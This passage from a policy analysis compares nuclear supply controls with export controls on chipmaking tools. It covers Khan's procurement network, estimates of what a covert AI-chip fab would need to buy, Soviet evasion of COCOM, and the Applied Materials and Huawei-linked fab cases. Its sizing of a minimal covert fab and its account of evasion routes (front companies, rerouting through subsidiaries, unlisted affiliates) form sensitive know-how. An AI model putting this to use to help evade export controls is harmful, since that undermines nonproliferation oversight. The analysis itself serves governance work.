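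Kemp's last premise is that a country could keep such a plant secret because it would be small and use little electricity. John McCone, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave a similar warning in 1960. If Kemp is right on all four points, supply controls can delay a determined state but can't stop it from enriching uranium. He therefore wants governments to pay more attention to the fears and ambitions that lead states to seek nuclear weapons.

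He does not want to abolish the controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he thinks they help limit the spread of more advanced centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. Jenkins notes that they also force a state to develop the technology at home and solve each problem as it arises, which takes time.

The historical count is the strongest part of the argument, but it is better evidence about rich countries than poor ones. Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries. His main example of large-scale use is the Soviet Union, which could draw on far more than 20 engineers. The one or two years are for a prototype. A plant needs thousands of machines that run reliably together, so a country still has much manufacturing and fault-finding to do after the first machine works.

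Kemp argues that centrifuge technology has not advanced in half a century while industry in developing countries has improved, so many of them could now do what only advanced countries could do then. This is plausible, but the cases of Pakistan, Iran and Libya don't test it, because all three used foreign designs.

### Whether controls bought useful years

David Albright and his co-authors read the same history differently. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, the summary of a presentation, makes a similar claim about Iraq, Iran and North Korea as well. A year before Kemp's article, Albright and colleagues argued that governments could stop or slow future seekers of nuclear weapons by restricting trade, because almost all previous ones had depended on foreign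 supplies.

Importing equipment does not prove that a country had to import it. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that industrialised countries often don't try to make everything at home, because they can easily buy it elsewhere. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge before it adopted Khan's. Iran set out to make its own pressure gauges when foreign ones became hard to get, but it still could not make the high-grade carbon fibre it wanted for its more advanced centrifuges. The evidence that countries depend on imports is therefore stronger for advanced centrifuges than for basic ones, and Kemp accepts that controls work better against the advanced ones.

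Both sides also agree that controls cause delay, and much of their disagreement is about how valuable that delay is. Its value has varied by country. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. Whatever had delayed Iraq until then was therefore decisive, although nobody could have planned on the invasion. In Libya, the difficulty of working with a controlled steel was probably one reason the rotors never arrived. If they had arrived in 2001, Libya would have had more to bargain with and perhaps less reason to give up its program.

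Iran's program best supports Kemp's argument. Delay gave inspectors and diplomats time to act, and the 2015 deal limited the programme for a few years. But Iran kept working, and by 2023 it had developed at least ten centrifuge models, according to RUSI. Delay helps only if somebody uses it to change what the buyer wants or to stop the programme by other means.

Nobody can say how much of each delay was due to controls, because the programmes also suffered from bad management. Kemp told MIT News that the hard part today is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thought weak institutions had limited Libya, and possibly Iraq, and that barriers to technology could make such weaknesses worse.

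### Montgomery's argument that help can slow a programme

Montgomery argues that a country with weak institutions may gain nothing from buying a ready-made plant, and may even lose time. After getting access to a technology, a country has to put it into use and then fit it into its existing programme, while other governments react. A procurement network helps mainly with access. Montgomery adds that those who seek help are often the least able to absorb it.

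His main example is Pakistan. Any rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds. A simple centrifuge has a single short rotor that spins below the lowest of these speeds. The design that Khan stole joined several tubes with flexible bellows into a longer rotor, which had to pass through such speeds without breaking. Urenco had abandoned this design before Khan took it. When Pakistan adopted the design in place of the simpler centrifuge, the country also had to redo its plans for the rest of the enrichment programme.

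Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simple centrifuges that countries developed themselves. (Pakistan had enriched uranium by 1978, so the six years presumably run to a later and more finished machine.)

The comparison is suggestive, but it is between a harder machine and an easier one. It shows that Khan's help led Pakistan to the harder design, but not that Pakistan would have finished the easier one in two years. Montgomery himself says that Pakistan's weak industry held back production at home.

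Khan's customers had the same difficulties. According to Montgomery, Iran realised that the P-1 was a poor design but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. *Ringing In Proliferation* concluded in 2005 that Iran, Libya and North Korea had been unable to cut their development times significantly. Montgomery adds that because others knew the design Iran had bought, they could sabotage its centrifuges more easily, including with Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged machines at Natanz.

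Montgomery also tested the argument statistically in a 2013 chapter, "Stop Helping Me", and found that states that succeeded without nuclear assistance had taken less time than states that received it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security* objects that the unassisted group included Russia, Britain and France, which had all learned from the American wartime programme by taking part in it or spying on it. Also, if weak programmes are the ones that ask for help, they will tend to be slower even when the help is useful, just as people who see a doctor tend to be less healthy than people who don't.

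Some of Khan's customers did benefit. Albright and Hinderstein judged that his drawings and components let Iran skip many difficult research steps. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, chose the better P-2 as its model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. An American visitor saw about 2,000 centrifuges there in 2010, according to RUSI. Montgomery correctly notes that this did nothing to speed up North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which used plutonium, but the centrifuges have since given the country a second source of bomb material. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of his 2013 chapter implies, namely that outside help can speed up a competent programme but does little for one that can't absorb it.

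### Which buyers a network can help

If both arguments are right, a procurement network plays a smaller role than the number of its deliveries would suggest. Kemp's argument implies that a state with good engineers can make basic centrifuges itself and uses a network only to save time or get a better machine, while Montgomery's implies that a state without good engineers will struggle to run what it buys. A network matters most to a buyer that needs the goods and can't make them, but that buyer is also the least likely to end up with a working plant.

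A procurement network can be decisive only for buyers that know enough to run the equipment, or can learn, but can't make it. Pakistan in the 1970s was probably one. There may be few such buyers for centrifuges, because a country that can keep thousands of them running can usually learn to build them, as Iran and North Korea did.

Buyers who can run equipment but not make it may be more common in chipmaking than in centrifuge programmes. Even the best chipmakers buy their tools from specialist firms, so a buyer could employ engineers with years of fab experience and still be unable to make the tools it needs. Kemp's argument about simple 1960s centrifuges also transfers badly, because the most advanced chipmaking tools are far more complex. A supplier's refusal would therefore hurt a skilled chipmaker more than a skilled centrifuge programme, and successful smuggling would help the chipmaker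 more.

The three meanings of success also apply to a fab. A restricted tool in a Chinese fab shows that the goods arrived. Whether the fab runs depends on how many working chips it gets from each wafer, and whether it meets its owner's aim depends on how many chips the owner needs.

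## What a covert chip fab would have to buy

The Malaysian factory could mistake Libya's centrifuge casings for oil and gas equipment. The first of the five conditions requires the goods a covert fab buys to have ordinary uses too.

A chipmaking tool can't be passed off as oil equipment, but many of the tools ordinarily used to make chips for cars and phones can also make AI chips. A company with a legitimate fab therefore has an excellent reason to order one, while a buyer in a country without fabs has almost none. A covert buyer would also need a plausible reason for every tool on a long list.

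### The tools and who makes them

The table covers the main steps in making a wafer. The number of foreign suppliers comes from CSET (2021), a survey of the chip supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. This number is only a rough guide to how many firms could supply an advanced version of each tool, because CSET leaves out minor suppliers and some of the firms it lists may not make the most advanced tools. The last column gives the market research firm Yole Group's estimates of the Chinese-made share of equipment in China in 2025.

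| Step | What the tool does | Leading suppliers outside China | Chinese makers | Chinese-made share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays thin films on the wafer | 4 for films built up one atomic layer at a time | NAURA, Piotech, AMEC | Over 30% |
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern | 1 for EUV, 2 for the most advanced DUV | SMEE, for older types | Under 5% |
| Coating and developing | Spreads the light-sensitive chemical and develops it after exposure | 2 | Kingsemi | About 12% |
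| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the film | 4 | AMEC, NAURA | Over 30% |
| Ion implantation | Drives other elements into the silicon | 3 or 4, depending on the type | CETC | About 12% |
| Cleaning | Removes residue between steps | 4 | NAURA, Kingsemi | Over 30% |
| Polishing | Flattens the surface | 5 | Hwatsing | Over 30% |
| Measurement and inspection | Checks dimensions and finds defects | 4 or 5 | RSIC, SMEE, AMEC | About 12% |

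These counts overstate the buyer's choice, because the same firms appear in several rows. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, five firms have 80 to 85 per cent of the world market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Applied Materials competes in most segments other than lithography and coating. A customer that made it suspicious when buying an implanter could hardly go back to it for a polisher. Khan avoided this problem because he had a list of nearly 100 suppliers.

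The big toolmakers also have little need for unknown customers at the moment. *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026) reports that leading Western, Korean and Japanese suppliers had lead times of up to 24 months. A large order won over the middleman for Iran's pressure gauges, but it is less likely to win over a toolmaker that has already sold two years' output.

China now has at least one toolmaker for every step of chipmaking, but many of the tools are not advanced. A later CSET analysis found that Chinese firms raised their share of the world market for deposition tools from 2 to 7 per cent between 2019 and 2024. They still had under 1 per cent of the market for atomic layer deposition, which the most advanced chips require. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found further Chinese gains in 2025 in implanters, deposition, etching and cleaning,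 while lithography remained one of the weakest categories.

China is strongest in etching. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025), a former White House official, told Congress that the five big toolmakers held the entire market for advanced etching tools, among other tools. That seems overstated, because CSET had reported in 2021 that TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, was using etchers from the Chinese firm AMEC for its 7- and 5-nanometre chips, though not for the finest features.

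ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026) ranks NAURA as the world's fifth-largest toolmaker in 2025, AMEC as the 13th and SMEE as the 20th. AMEC's chairman said in 2025 that the company's products covered only 30 per cent of equipment categories. He hoped that AMEC and its partners would cover 60 per cent of the high-end categories in five to ten years.

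Estimates of China's overall dependence on foreign tools differ. Yole Group puts the Chinese-made share of equipment at 23.2 per cent in 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2021. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) puts it at about 35 per cent. Lee (2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, explains that the lower figure is a share of the money Chinese companies spent on new tools, and the higher one is a share of the tools installed in their fabs. Both could be right if Chinese makers mostly sell the cheaper machines.

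The estimates for lithography do conflict. The trade magazine Bits&Chips puts the Chinese-made share at 18 per cent, several times Yole's figure. The two sources may define the category differently, since Yole says Chinese lithography firms concentrate on machines for packaging, which need less precision. On either estimate, Chinese fabs import most of their lithography equipment.

A fab can only make chips as advanced as its weakest type of tool allows. McGuire estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. Lithography is presumably the reason, because CSET credited Chinese polishing tools with reaching 14 nanometres several years ago. A covert fab in China might buy most of its tools domestically and still need foreign machines for a few steps, while a fab in a country without toolmakers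 would have to import all of its machines.

### Masks, memory and packaging

The steps in the table produce a wafer of processors, which can't run an AI system on their own. The fab also needs photomasks before it can start, and each finished processor needs fast memory and a package that connects the two.

CSET listed four leading makers of the electron-beam machines that write masks and four leading makers of the tools that inspect and repair them. None were Chinese in 2021. A fab can use one set of masks for thousands of wafers, so a small fab might order masks from an outside firm instead of buying these machines. The mask maker would then have a copy of the chip's circuit pattern, and its engineers might learn a good deal from it about the chip's purpose.

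Memory is a larger problem. AI accelerators use *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data quickly. Suppose each accelerator needs five stacks of eight memory chips, and a memory wafer yields 400 good chips. Then 100,000 accelerators need 4 million memory chips, or 10,000 wafers. That is several times the number of wafers needed for the processors (calculated below). Memory chips also require a different manufacturing process, and so another production line.

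A buyer in China might be able to divert memory from a known fab instead. *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026), a document for investors, says the Chinese company YMTC plans to devote half of a new fab in Wuhan to memory for these stacks in 2027. A buyer elsewhere would have to import finished stacks, which would be much harder to explain than a pressure gauge or a pump because they have few uses outside AI accelerators and similar high-performance chips.

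Packaging used to be a relatively simple part of chipmaking. It has become more demanding because, as CSET explains, the density of connections between processor and memory has grown much more slowly than the density of transistors. These connections now often limit a chip's speed. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, described a shortage of some kinds of advanced packaging in 2026, so even legitimate chip designers were competing for it.

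China is better placed in packaging than in lithography. Four of the ten largest contract packaging firms in 2024 were Chinese, according to CSET's later analysis. But Chinese toolmakers had only 7 per cent of the market for advanced packaging tools, and Tavenner found that in 2025 they lost some ground in every major category of assembly, test and packaging equipment. A covert fab would also need testing machines to find out which of its chips worked. Chinese firms had about 5 per cent of the market for machines that test complex processors in 2024.

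### How many tools a fab has

Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, provides a rare public count of the tools in a small chip line. It is building a fab in Hokkaido to make 2-nanometre chips, starting with a pilot line. It broke ground in September 2023 and had connected more than 200 tools by June 2025, according to the electronics magazine AEI. It made its first prototypes the following month. The company's president did not say how many of them worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025).

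Commercial fabs are much larger. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab has 1,200 tools and costs about $10 billion. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, puts the number at 2,000 tools for a very large fab costing more than $20 billion, Semiconductor Digest reports. Those 2,000 tools need an average of 50 connections each to gases, water, power and other services. At that rate, even a line of 200 tools would need 10,000 connections.

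If tools account for 70 to 80 per cent of the cost, they average roughly $6–8 million each in these two examples. At that average, 200 tools would cost $1.2–1.6 billion. Tools for an advanced line would probably cost more, because a small fab has fewer copies of the cheap machines but still needs the expensive ones. The cost alone would not stop a determined state. Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, according to the House Select Committee, and an extra $1.6 billion would add about 4 per cent to that.

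Intel also lists 1,500 pieces of utility equipment in its typical fab. The systems that support its clean room include pumps, transformers, chillers and compressors. Other industries use most of these too, so the first condition holds for them much as it did for the centrifuge casings. However, they are a minor part of the cost. Quartz (2026) estimates that the building accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of a plant. Services such as ventilation and pure water make up close to two-thirds of that, or 13 to 20 per cent of the total.

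### The smallest useful fab

A covert fab could be much smaller than Intel's if its owner wanted few chips. Suppose the owner wanted 100,000 large AI chips in a year, each as powerful as an H100. That would be about a third of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It would also be more than 6,000 times Scher and colleagues' proposed monitoring threshold of 16 H100s.

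If a wafer holds 60 *dies*, the separate blocks of circuitry that become chips, and 60 per cent of them work, each wafer gives 36 good dies. The fab would then need about 2,800 wafers, or about 230 a month. In 2021 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had a 14-nanometre line with a capacity of 6,000 wafers a month, which CSET put at 0.2 per cent of world capacity for chips at least that advanced. The covert fab would need less than 4 per cent of that line's capacity.

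The result depends heavily on the yield, the share of dies that work, and on how good each chip is. McGuire estimated in 2025 that the best American AI chips were five times better than the best Chinese chip. At that ratio, a fab would need to make 500,000 of the Chinese chips to match the computing power of 100,000 American ones.

| Wafers a month for the same computing power | 80% yield | 60% yield | 20% yield |
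|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips of the better kind | 170 | 230 | 690 |
| 500,000 chips one-fifth as good | 870 | 1,160 | 3,470 |

An inexperienced fab making inferior chips might therefore need 15 times as many wafers as in the first calculation. Some accelerators also combine two large dies, which would double every figure in the table, and packaging would ruin some good dies.

Much older generations quickly become impractical. McGuire counts 90 nanometres as nine generations behind the leading edge. If each generation doubled the computing power of a die, a 90-nanometre fab would need 512 times as many dies for the same computing power, or nearly 120,000 wafers a month even at 60 per cent yield. The doubling is only a rule of thumb, but such a fab would not be small. It would need about 20 times the capacity of SMIC's 14-nanometre line in 2021.

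The number of tools does not fall in proportion to the number of wafers. For each kind of tool, the fab needs

*n* = *W* × *s* ÷ *c*, rounded up to a whole number,

where *W* is the number of wafers a month, *s* is how many times each wafer goes through that kind of tool, and *c* is how many passes one machine can do in a month. Once *W* × *s* is smaller than *c*, the answer is one machine, and it stays at one however few wafers the fab makes.

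A lithography machine, for example, would be idle for most of the month. According to TrendForce, one of ASML's recent EUV machines can process up to 220 wafers an hour. If each wafer needed 60 exposures and a single machine could do them all at that speed, the 230 wafers would need 13,800 exposures, which would take about 63 hours, or less than three days. At a fifth of the speed, they would take 13 days. A real fab would divide the exposures among several types of lithography machine, so each would be idle for even longer.

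Even one advanced chip requires the dozens of distinct machines that IAPS mentions, so a fab's tool count can't shrink in proportion to its output. If a fab with 1,200 tools processed 40,000 wafers a month, proportional scaling would imply only seven tools for a fab processing 230.

The practical minimum is probably well above that. Each row of the table of tools covers many different machines. AMEC alone has developed 26 plasma etching systems, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). A fab would not need all of them, but it can't etch every material with the same one either. It may also need to keep some materials in separate machines to avoid contamination. And with only one machine of each kind, any breakdown would stop the whole line. For an advanced chip, Rapidus's 200 or so tools may be closer to the minimum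 than a few dozen. (Rapidus intends to go on to mass production, so some of its tools may be more than a bare line would need.)

Choosing a somewhat older chip generation would reduce the number of process steps more than the types of equipment the fab had to buy. The consultancy BCG has found that each major new node adds 5 to 15 per cent more mask layers, which also means more process steps. Going back three nodes would remove 14 to 34 per cent of the layers. Cutting the 500-step process described earlier to 375 steps would raise its yield from 61 to 69 per cent. But the fab would still need machines to deposit, coat, expose, etch, implant, clean, polish and measure. The main machine it could avoid buying is the EUV machine, which CSET considered necessary for mass production at 5 nanometres but not at 7.

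A buyer who wants half as many chips therefore needs smaller amounts of silicon and chemicals but nearly as many tools. A network that equipped a line for 100,000 chips a year would already have bought most of what it needed to make several times as many.

### Dividing the work among workshops

Khan's associates had workshops make centrifuge parts. Doing the same for chipmaking tools would be much harder, even if the total number of parts were no larger.

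Libya ordered about a million parts, of only about 100 kinds. A small fab with 200 tools averaging 5,000 parts each would also contain a million parts, though the 5,000 is only an assumption, and McGuire says an EUV machine has more than 100,000. But if the fab had two each of 100 kinds of tool, and the different kinds shared no parts, its tools could contain up to 500,000 kinds of part.

Many of these parts would be standard items such as screws, cables and valves. Even if nine-tenths were standard, somebody would still have to make the other 50,000 kinds. The Malaysian factory made 14 kinds of part. If every factory made that many, about seven could make all the parts of a P-2 centrifuge, but making the 50,000 kinds for the fab's tools would take more than 3,500. Each additional factory would also give somebody another chance to ask questions.

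Production runs would also be short. A workshop that makes thousands of identical flanges can learn from the first bad ones, but one that makes two copies of a very precise part has almost no chance to improve. The smaller order is also less profitable and more likely to make the workshop's owner wonder what it is for. The buyer would probably have to explain in detail what the part must do, which might reveal what the machine was.

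Some parts come from only one supplier. The House Select Committee quotes ASML's statement that the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. ASML told investors that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. These optics resemble the steel rotors that Khan's network failed to deliver to Libya in quantity, though the network did not depend on one company for the rotors.

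ASML's reliance on Zeiss also shows that toolmakers divide the work among suppliers, which they can do because they have the drawings and expertise. The closest equivalent to Khan's method would be for a toolmaker in the buyer's own country to import components and assemble the tools there. Some of the subsystems McGuire describes, such as vacuum pumps and radio-frequency generators, have uses outside chipmaking, so the first condition fits them better than finished tools.

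Export controls on such components vary by country. The United States has blocked sales of American components to most major Chinese toolmakers. When McGuire testified in November 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had no similar rule and restricted only components specially designed for tools they already controlled. The House Select Committee has recommended restricting exports to China of components important for making chipmaking tools. Until governments do so, a Chinese toolmaker can buy many of them openly, without the cover stories that Khan's associates needed.

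How far the first condition holds thus depends on the buyer's existing industry. A country like Libya could easily buy the chillers and transformers, but it would have to explain an order for even one advanced etcher. A country with a few ordinary fabs could explain some tools as replacements or an expansion. It would have trouble explaining 200 tools, a sixth of what Intel puts in a typical fab, unless its chip industry was growing quickly. Fabs in China buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools a year, so the purchases would look normal there, and the buyer would mainly have to hide which building the tools went to.

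## Chipmaking tools that have already got past export controls

Unlike Khan's network, which never dealt in chipmaking tools, Soviet buyers obtained thousands of them in the 1970s and early 1980s despite Western export controls. This makes their campaign the nearest historical parallel to equipping a covert fab. China has since bought far more foreign tools than the Soviet Union did, most of them legally.

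### Soviet buyers in the Cold War

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or COCOM, to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Its lists included many chipmaking tools. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, published by the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1985, describes what the American government knew about Soviet efforts to evade the lists. The report was meant to make Western firms and governments more careful, which was a reason to dwell on Soviet successes, but its figures are unusually specific.

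Soviet officials ran two buying programmes. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, wanted single examples of Western machines to study and copy. One such machine was an American memory-chip tester, and copying it saved Soviet engineers several hundred man-years of work. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought tools in bulk for immediate use on production lines.

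The bulk purchases came to more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment in about ten years, covering every stage of production. That is about twice as many tools as Intel puts in a typical fab today, although the Soviet Union spread them over many plants and could have bought some of them legally. The paper's examples, from two consecutive years in the early 1970s, include 163 diffusion furnaces, which heat wafers so that other elements soak into the silicon, and 54 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon for the wafers. They also include only ten mask aligners, the ordinary lithography machines of the time, and four circuit testers. The authors thought a single deal had sometimes supplied an entire production line.

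The trade ministry department responsible grew from about 12 staff in 1970 to about 70 in 1983, and intelligence officers held many of its posts. They left much of the work to private traders, who charged a fee or took a commission. The traders found the equipment, set up front companies and arranged the shipping, and sometimes tested and serviced the machines after delivery. They usually made their agreements in Moscow, where Western police could not watch them. The American government had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that diverted goods of all kinds to the Soviet bloc, and suspected there were many more.

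One of these traders was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven American computers useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on the way.

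The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Cubans Got Advanced U.S. Technology* describes a smaller case from 1985, in which $2.4 million worth of American goods went illegally to Cuba and the Soviet Union. The most advanced chipmaking equipment among them went to Switzerland first.

These methods resemble those of Khan's associates and Iran's brokers. But the Soviet traders were buying whole machines with an obvious use, so they lied about who would use them rather than what they were for.

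### Why the Soviet bloc still fell behind

The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the equipment was largely responsible for cutting the West's lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* called the role of Western equipment and technology in Soviet chip production "very important, if not crucial". Neither agency could inspect Soviet fabs, so the estimates of the lead are rough.

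A Western lead of four to six years was still large. The number of transistors on a leading chip was doubling about every two years, so a Soviet chip would have had between a quarter and an eighth as many as its Western equivalent. Western toolmakers also kept improving their machines, so a buyer who wanted to keep up had to smuggle in a new set every few years. The American assessment predicted that the Soviet Union would remain dependent on Western technology into the 1990s, and attributed this to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West.

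The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* describes more practical problems. Soviet computer users got poor help with installation and waited a long time for maintenance, and manufacturers heard little from them about what was going wrong. The agency thought similar reasons explained the lag in microelectronics. Western chipmakers could report problems to their toolmakers and get a better machine, but a Soviet fab could hardly do that with a smuggled tool.

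East Germany helped the Soviet Union obtain Western technology. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, East German and Czechoslovak agents probably found it easier to operate in Western Europe than Soviet agents did. East Germany also spent heavily on its own chip industry. In September 1988 it presented a prototype of a one-megabit memory chip, which Japanese firms were already mass-producing. The country ceased to exist two years later without having mass-produced the chip. It had about 16 million people and was trying to reproduce an industry that the West divided among specialised firms in several countries.

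The Soviet Union wanted military and industrial parity with the West, but a covert fab only has to make enough chips that are good enough, and chips a few years behind the best might do. The Soviet record is therefore more encouraging for a covert buyer than the failure to catch up suggests. Western governments were also slow to understand what was happening. American officials said in 1985 that they had only recently learned the full extent of the Soviet effort, after more than a decade of purchases.

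But the tools of the 1970s were much simpler than today's, and more companies made them. The Soviet Union had also made no promise to limit its chip production, so it only had to hide where the tools came from. The owner of a covert fab would have to hide the building as well.

### What the rules forbid in late 2026

COCOM restricted trade with the whole Soviet bloc, whereas present rules let China buy many of the tools it wants. Whether a sale is legal depends on the machine, the customer and the country of manufacture. The table summarises the main rules as the House Select Committee on the CCP described them in 2025, with the Dutch dates taken from the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

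| Country | Sales to any buyer in China | Sales to particular buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence needed for more than three dozen types of tool used only for advanced chips | Licence needed for any American tool, and for servicing it, if the fab makes advanced chips |
| Netherlands | No EUV machines since 2019, and no top-end DUV machines since 2023 | Restrictions on some tools for some users |
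| Japan | Controls similar to the American ones on advanced tools | Restrictions on some tools for some users |

For processors, "advanced" means 14 or 16 nanometres and smaller. The United States also requires a licence for American goods of any kind going to a company on its Entity List, a register of foreign firms it considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. It extends some controls to tools that foreign companies make with American technology, but exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

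These differences allow a Chinese fab to replace an American supplier with one from another country. The House Select Committee found that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers earned substantially more from restricted Chinese companies as the American rules tightened. A seller also doesn't need an American licence to send an unrestricted Chinese fab a tool that suits both ordinary and advanced chips, even though the fab could later use it to make advanced chips or pass it to another company.

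The United States may soon close part of this gap with the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would cover most of the DUV machines China can still buy. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* estimated in October 2026 that the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. By early December Congress had not yet passed it, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had also softened a ban on servicing restricted machines into a requirement to get American permission. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan time, eight months according to the Hindustan Times, to adopt similar rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies.

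### Applied Materials and SMIC

The best-documented recent violation involved a toolmaker rather than a smuggler. On 11 February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a settlement with Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary. BIS alleged that they had sent ion implanters to SMIC without the necessary licences. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarises the case in *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026).

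BIS put SMIC and six of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in December 2020. It had also issued an "is informed" letter that year, a direct notice to a company that certain sales need a licence. Applied Materials partly built ion implanters in the United States, then shipped them with further components to its subsidiary in South Korea, which finished and tested them and sent them on to SMIC. BIS counted 56 such shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million.

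Applied Materials relied on substantial transformation, a concept from customs law under which goods can acquire a new country of origin if work done in that country turns them into a different product. It took the view that assembly in South Korea made the implanters foreign, so American export controls might not apply. BIS replied that production had begun in the United States and that few, if any, of the parts had come to South Korea from any other country. It therefore treated the finished machines as American, and considered the arrangement an attempt to evade the controls.

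Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allowed. It was the second-largest civil penalty BIS had ever imposed. The company must also do two internal audits of its sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and BIS can suspend the company's right to export if it breaks the terms within three years. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action.

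The average shipment was worth about $2.3 million, well below the price of many chipmaking tools, so some of the 56 shipments may have contained parts rather than complete machines. Even so, China still depends heavily on foreign suppliers for this type of tool. The penalty came three and a half years after the last shipment, and none of the terms that Arnold & Porter lists requires anyone to recover the equipment.

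A covert fab could not easily obtain tools in this way. Applied Materials knew who its customer was and had a legal argument it could defend to its own lawyers and, later, to BIS. A company that supplied a fab banned by treaty would have no such argument, and every employee who learned of the sale could expose it. However, the case suggests that a large toolmaker may look hard for a way to keep supplying an important customer after its government objects.

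### The fabs linked to Huawei

Huawei is on the Entity List, but it may not need to buy tools in its own name. The House Select Committee describes a "clandestine network" of chipmakers that appear independent but work for Huawei. A new company that isn't on the list orders tools, which the toolmakers can legally supply, and uses them to make chips Huawei has designed. American officials may eventually discover the connection and list the company, but by then it already has much of its equipment.

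Four of the companies that the committee names are in the table.

| Company | Reported link to Huawei | Year of American listing |
|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | Described as a major Huawei fab | 2022 |
| SwaySure | Same state owner as PXW | 2024 |
| Pengxinxu (PST) | Same state owner as PXW | 2024 |
| SiEn | Earlier talks with Huawei about investment | 2024 |

From 2022 to 2024, SwaySure, PST and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers. The United States did not list them until December 2024. The committee also thinks Lam Research may have moved some sales from already restricted companies to newer ones that were not restricted, though it did not accuse Lam of breaking the law.

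The published evidence for these links is uneven. PXW, SwaySure and PST are all owned by an investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen, which also owns SiCarrier, a toolmaker that works with Huawei. But a city might well own several chip companies without running them all for Huawei's benefit. For SiEn's link to Huawei, the committee relies partly on reports that Huawei had considered investing in it. The committee also had sales data from the toolmakers, which leave little doubt that the companies were buying a great deal of equipment, whoever it was for.

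The United States has tried to restrict unlisted affiliates with a general rule. The Entity List used to cover only the companies named on it, so a separate, unlisted subsidiary could still buy restricted goods. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

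The rule might not have covered Huawei's network anyway. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that it depends on ownership, not control. A firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another would fall under the rule, but a firm owned 49 per cent by a listed company that also chose most of its directors would not. A new fab owned by a city government that is not on the list stays outside the rule, even if Huawei supplies the designs and takes all the chips.

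In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters telling Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to stop some shipments to Hua Hong, which is China's second-largest contract chipmaker rather than a front company. *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, says the letters covered two sites. One was Fab 6 in Shanghai, which Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali advertised as a plant for 22- and 28-nanometre chips. Reuters' sources said Huali had been developing 7-nanometre chips there since 2025 with SiCarrier's help. The other site was not on Huali's website and was apparently still under construction.

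Huawei reportedly intended to move some of its AI chip production to Hua Hong, and Huali planned to begin with a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month. That output is not large for a commercial fab, but it would be enough for the covert fab considered earlier. The Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield of Chinese firms making advanced chips on older lithography machines at about 40 per cent. At that yield, a fab would need about 350 wafers a month to make 100,000 large AI chips a year, or about 1,740 to make 500,000 inferior ones.

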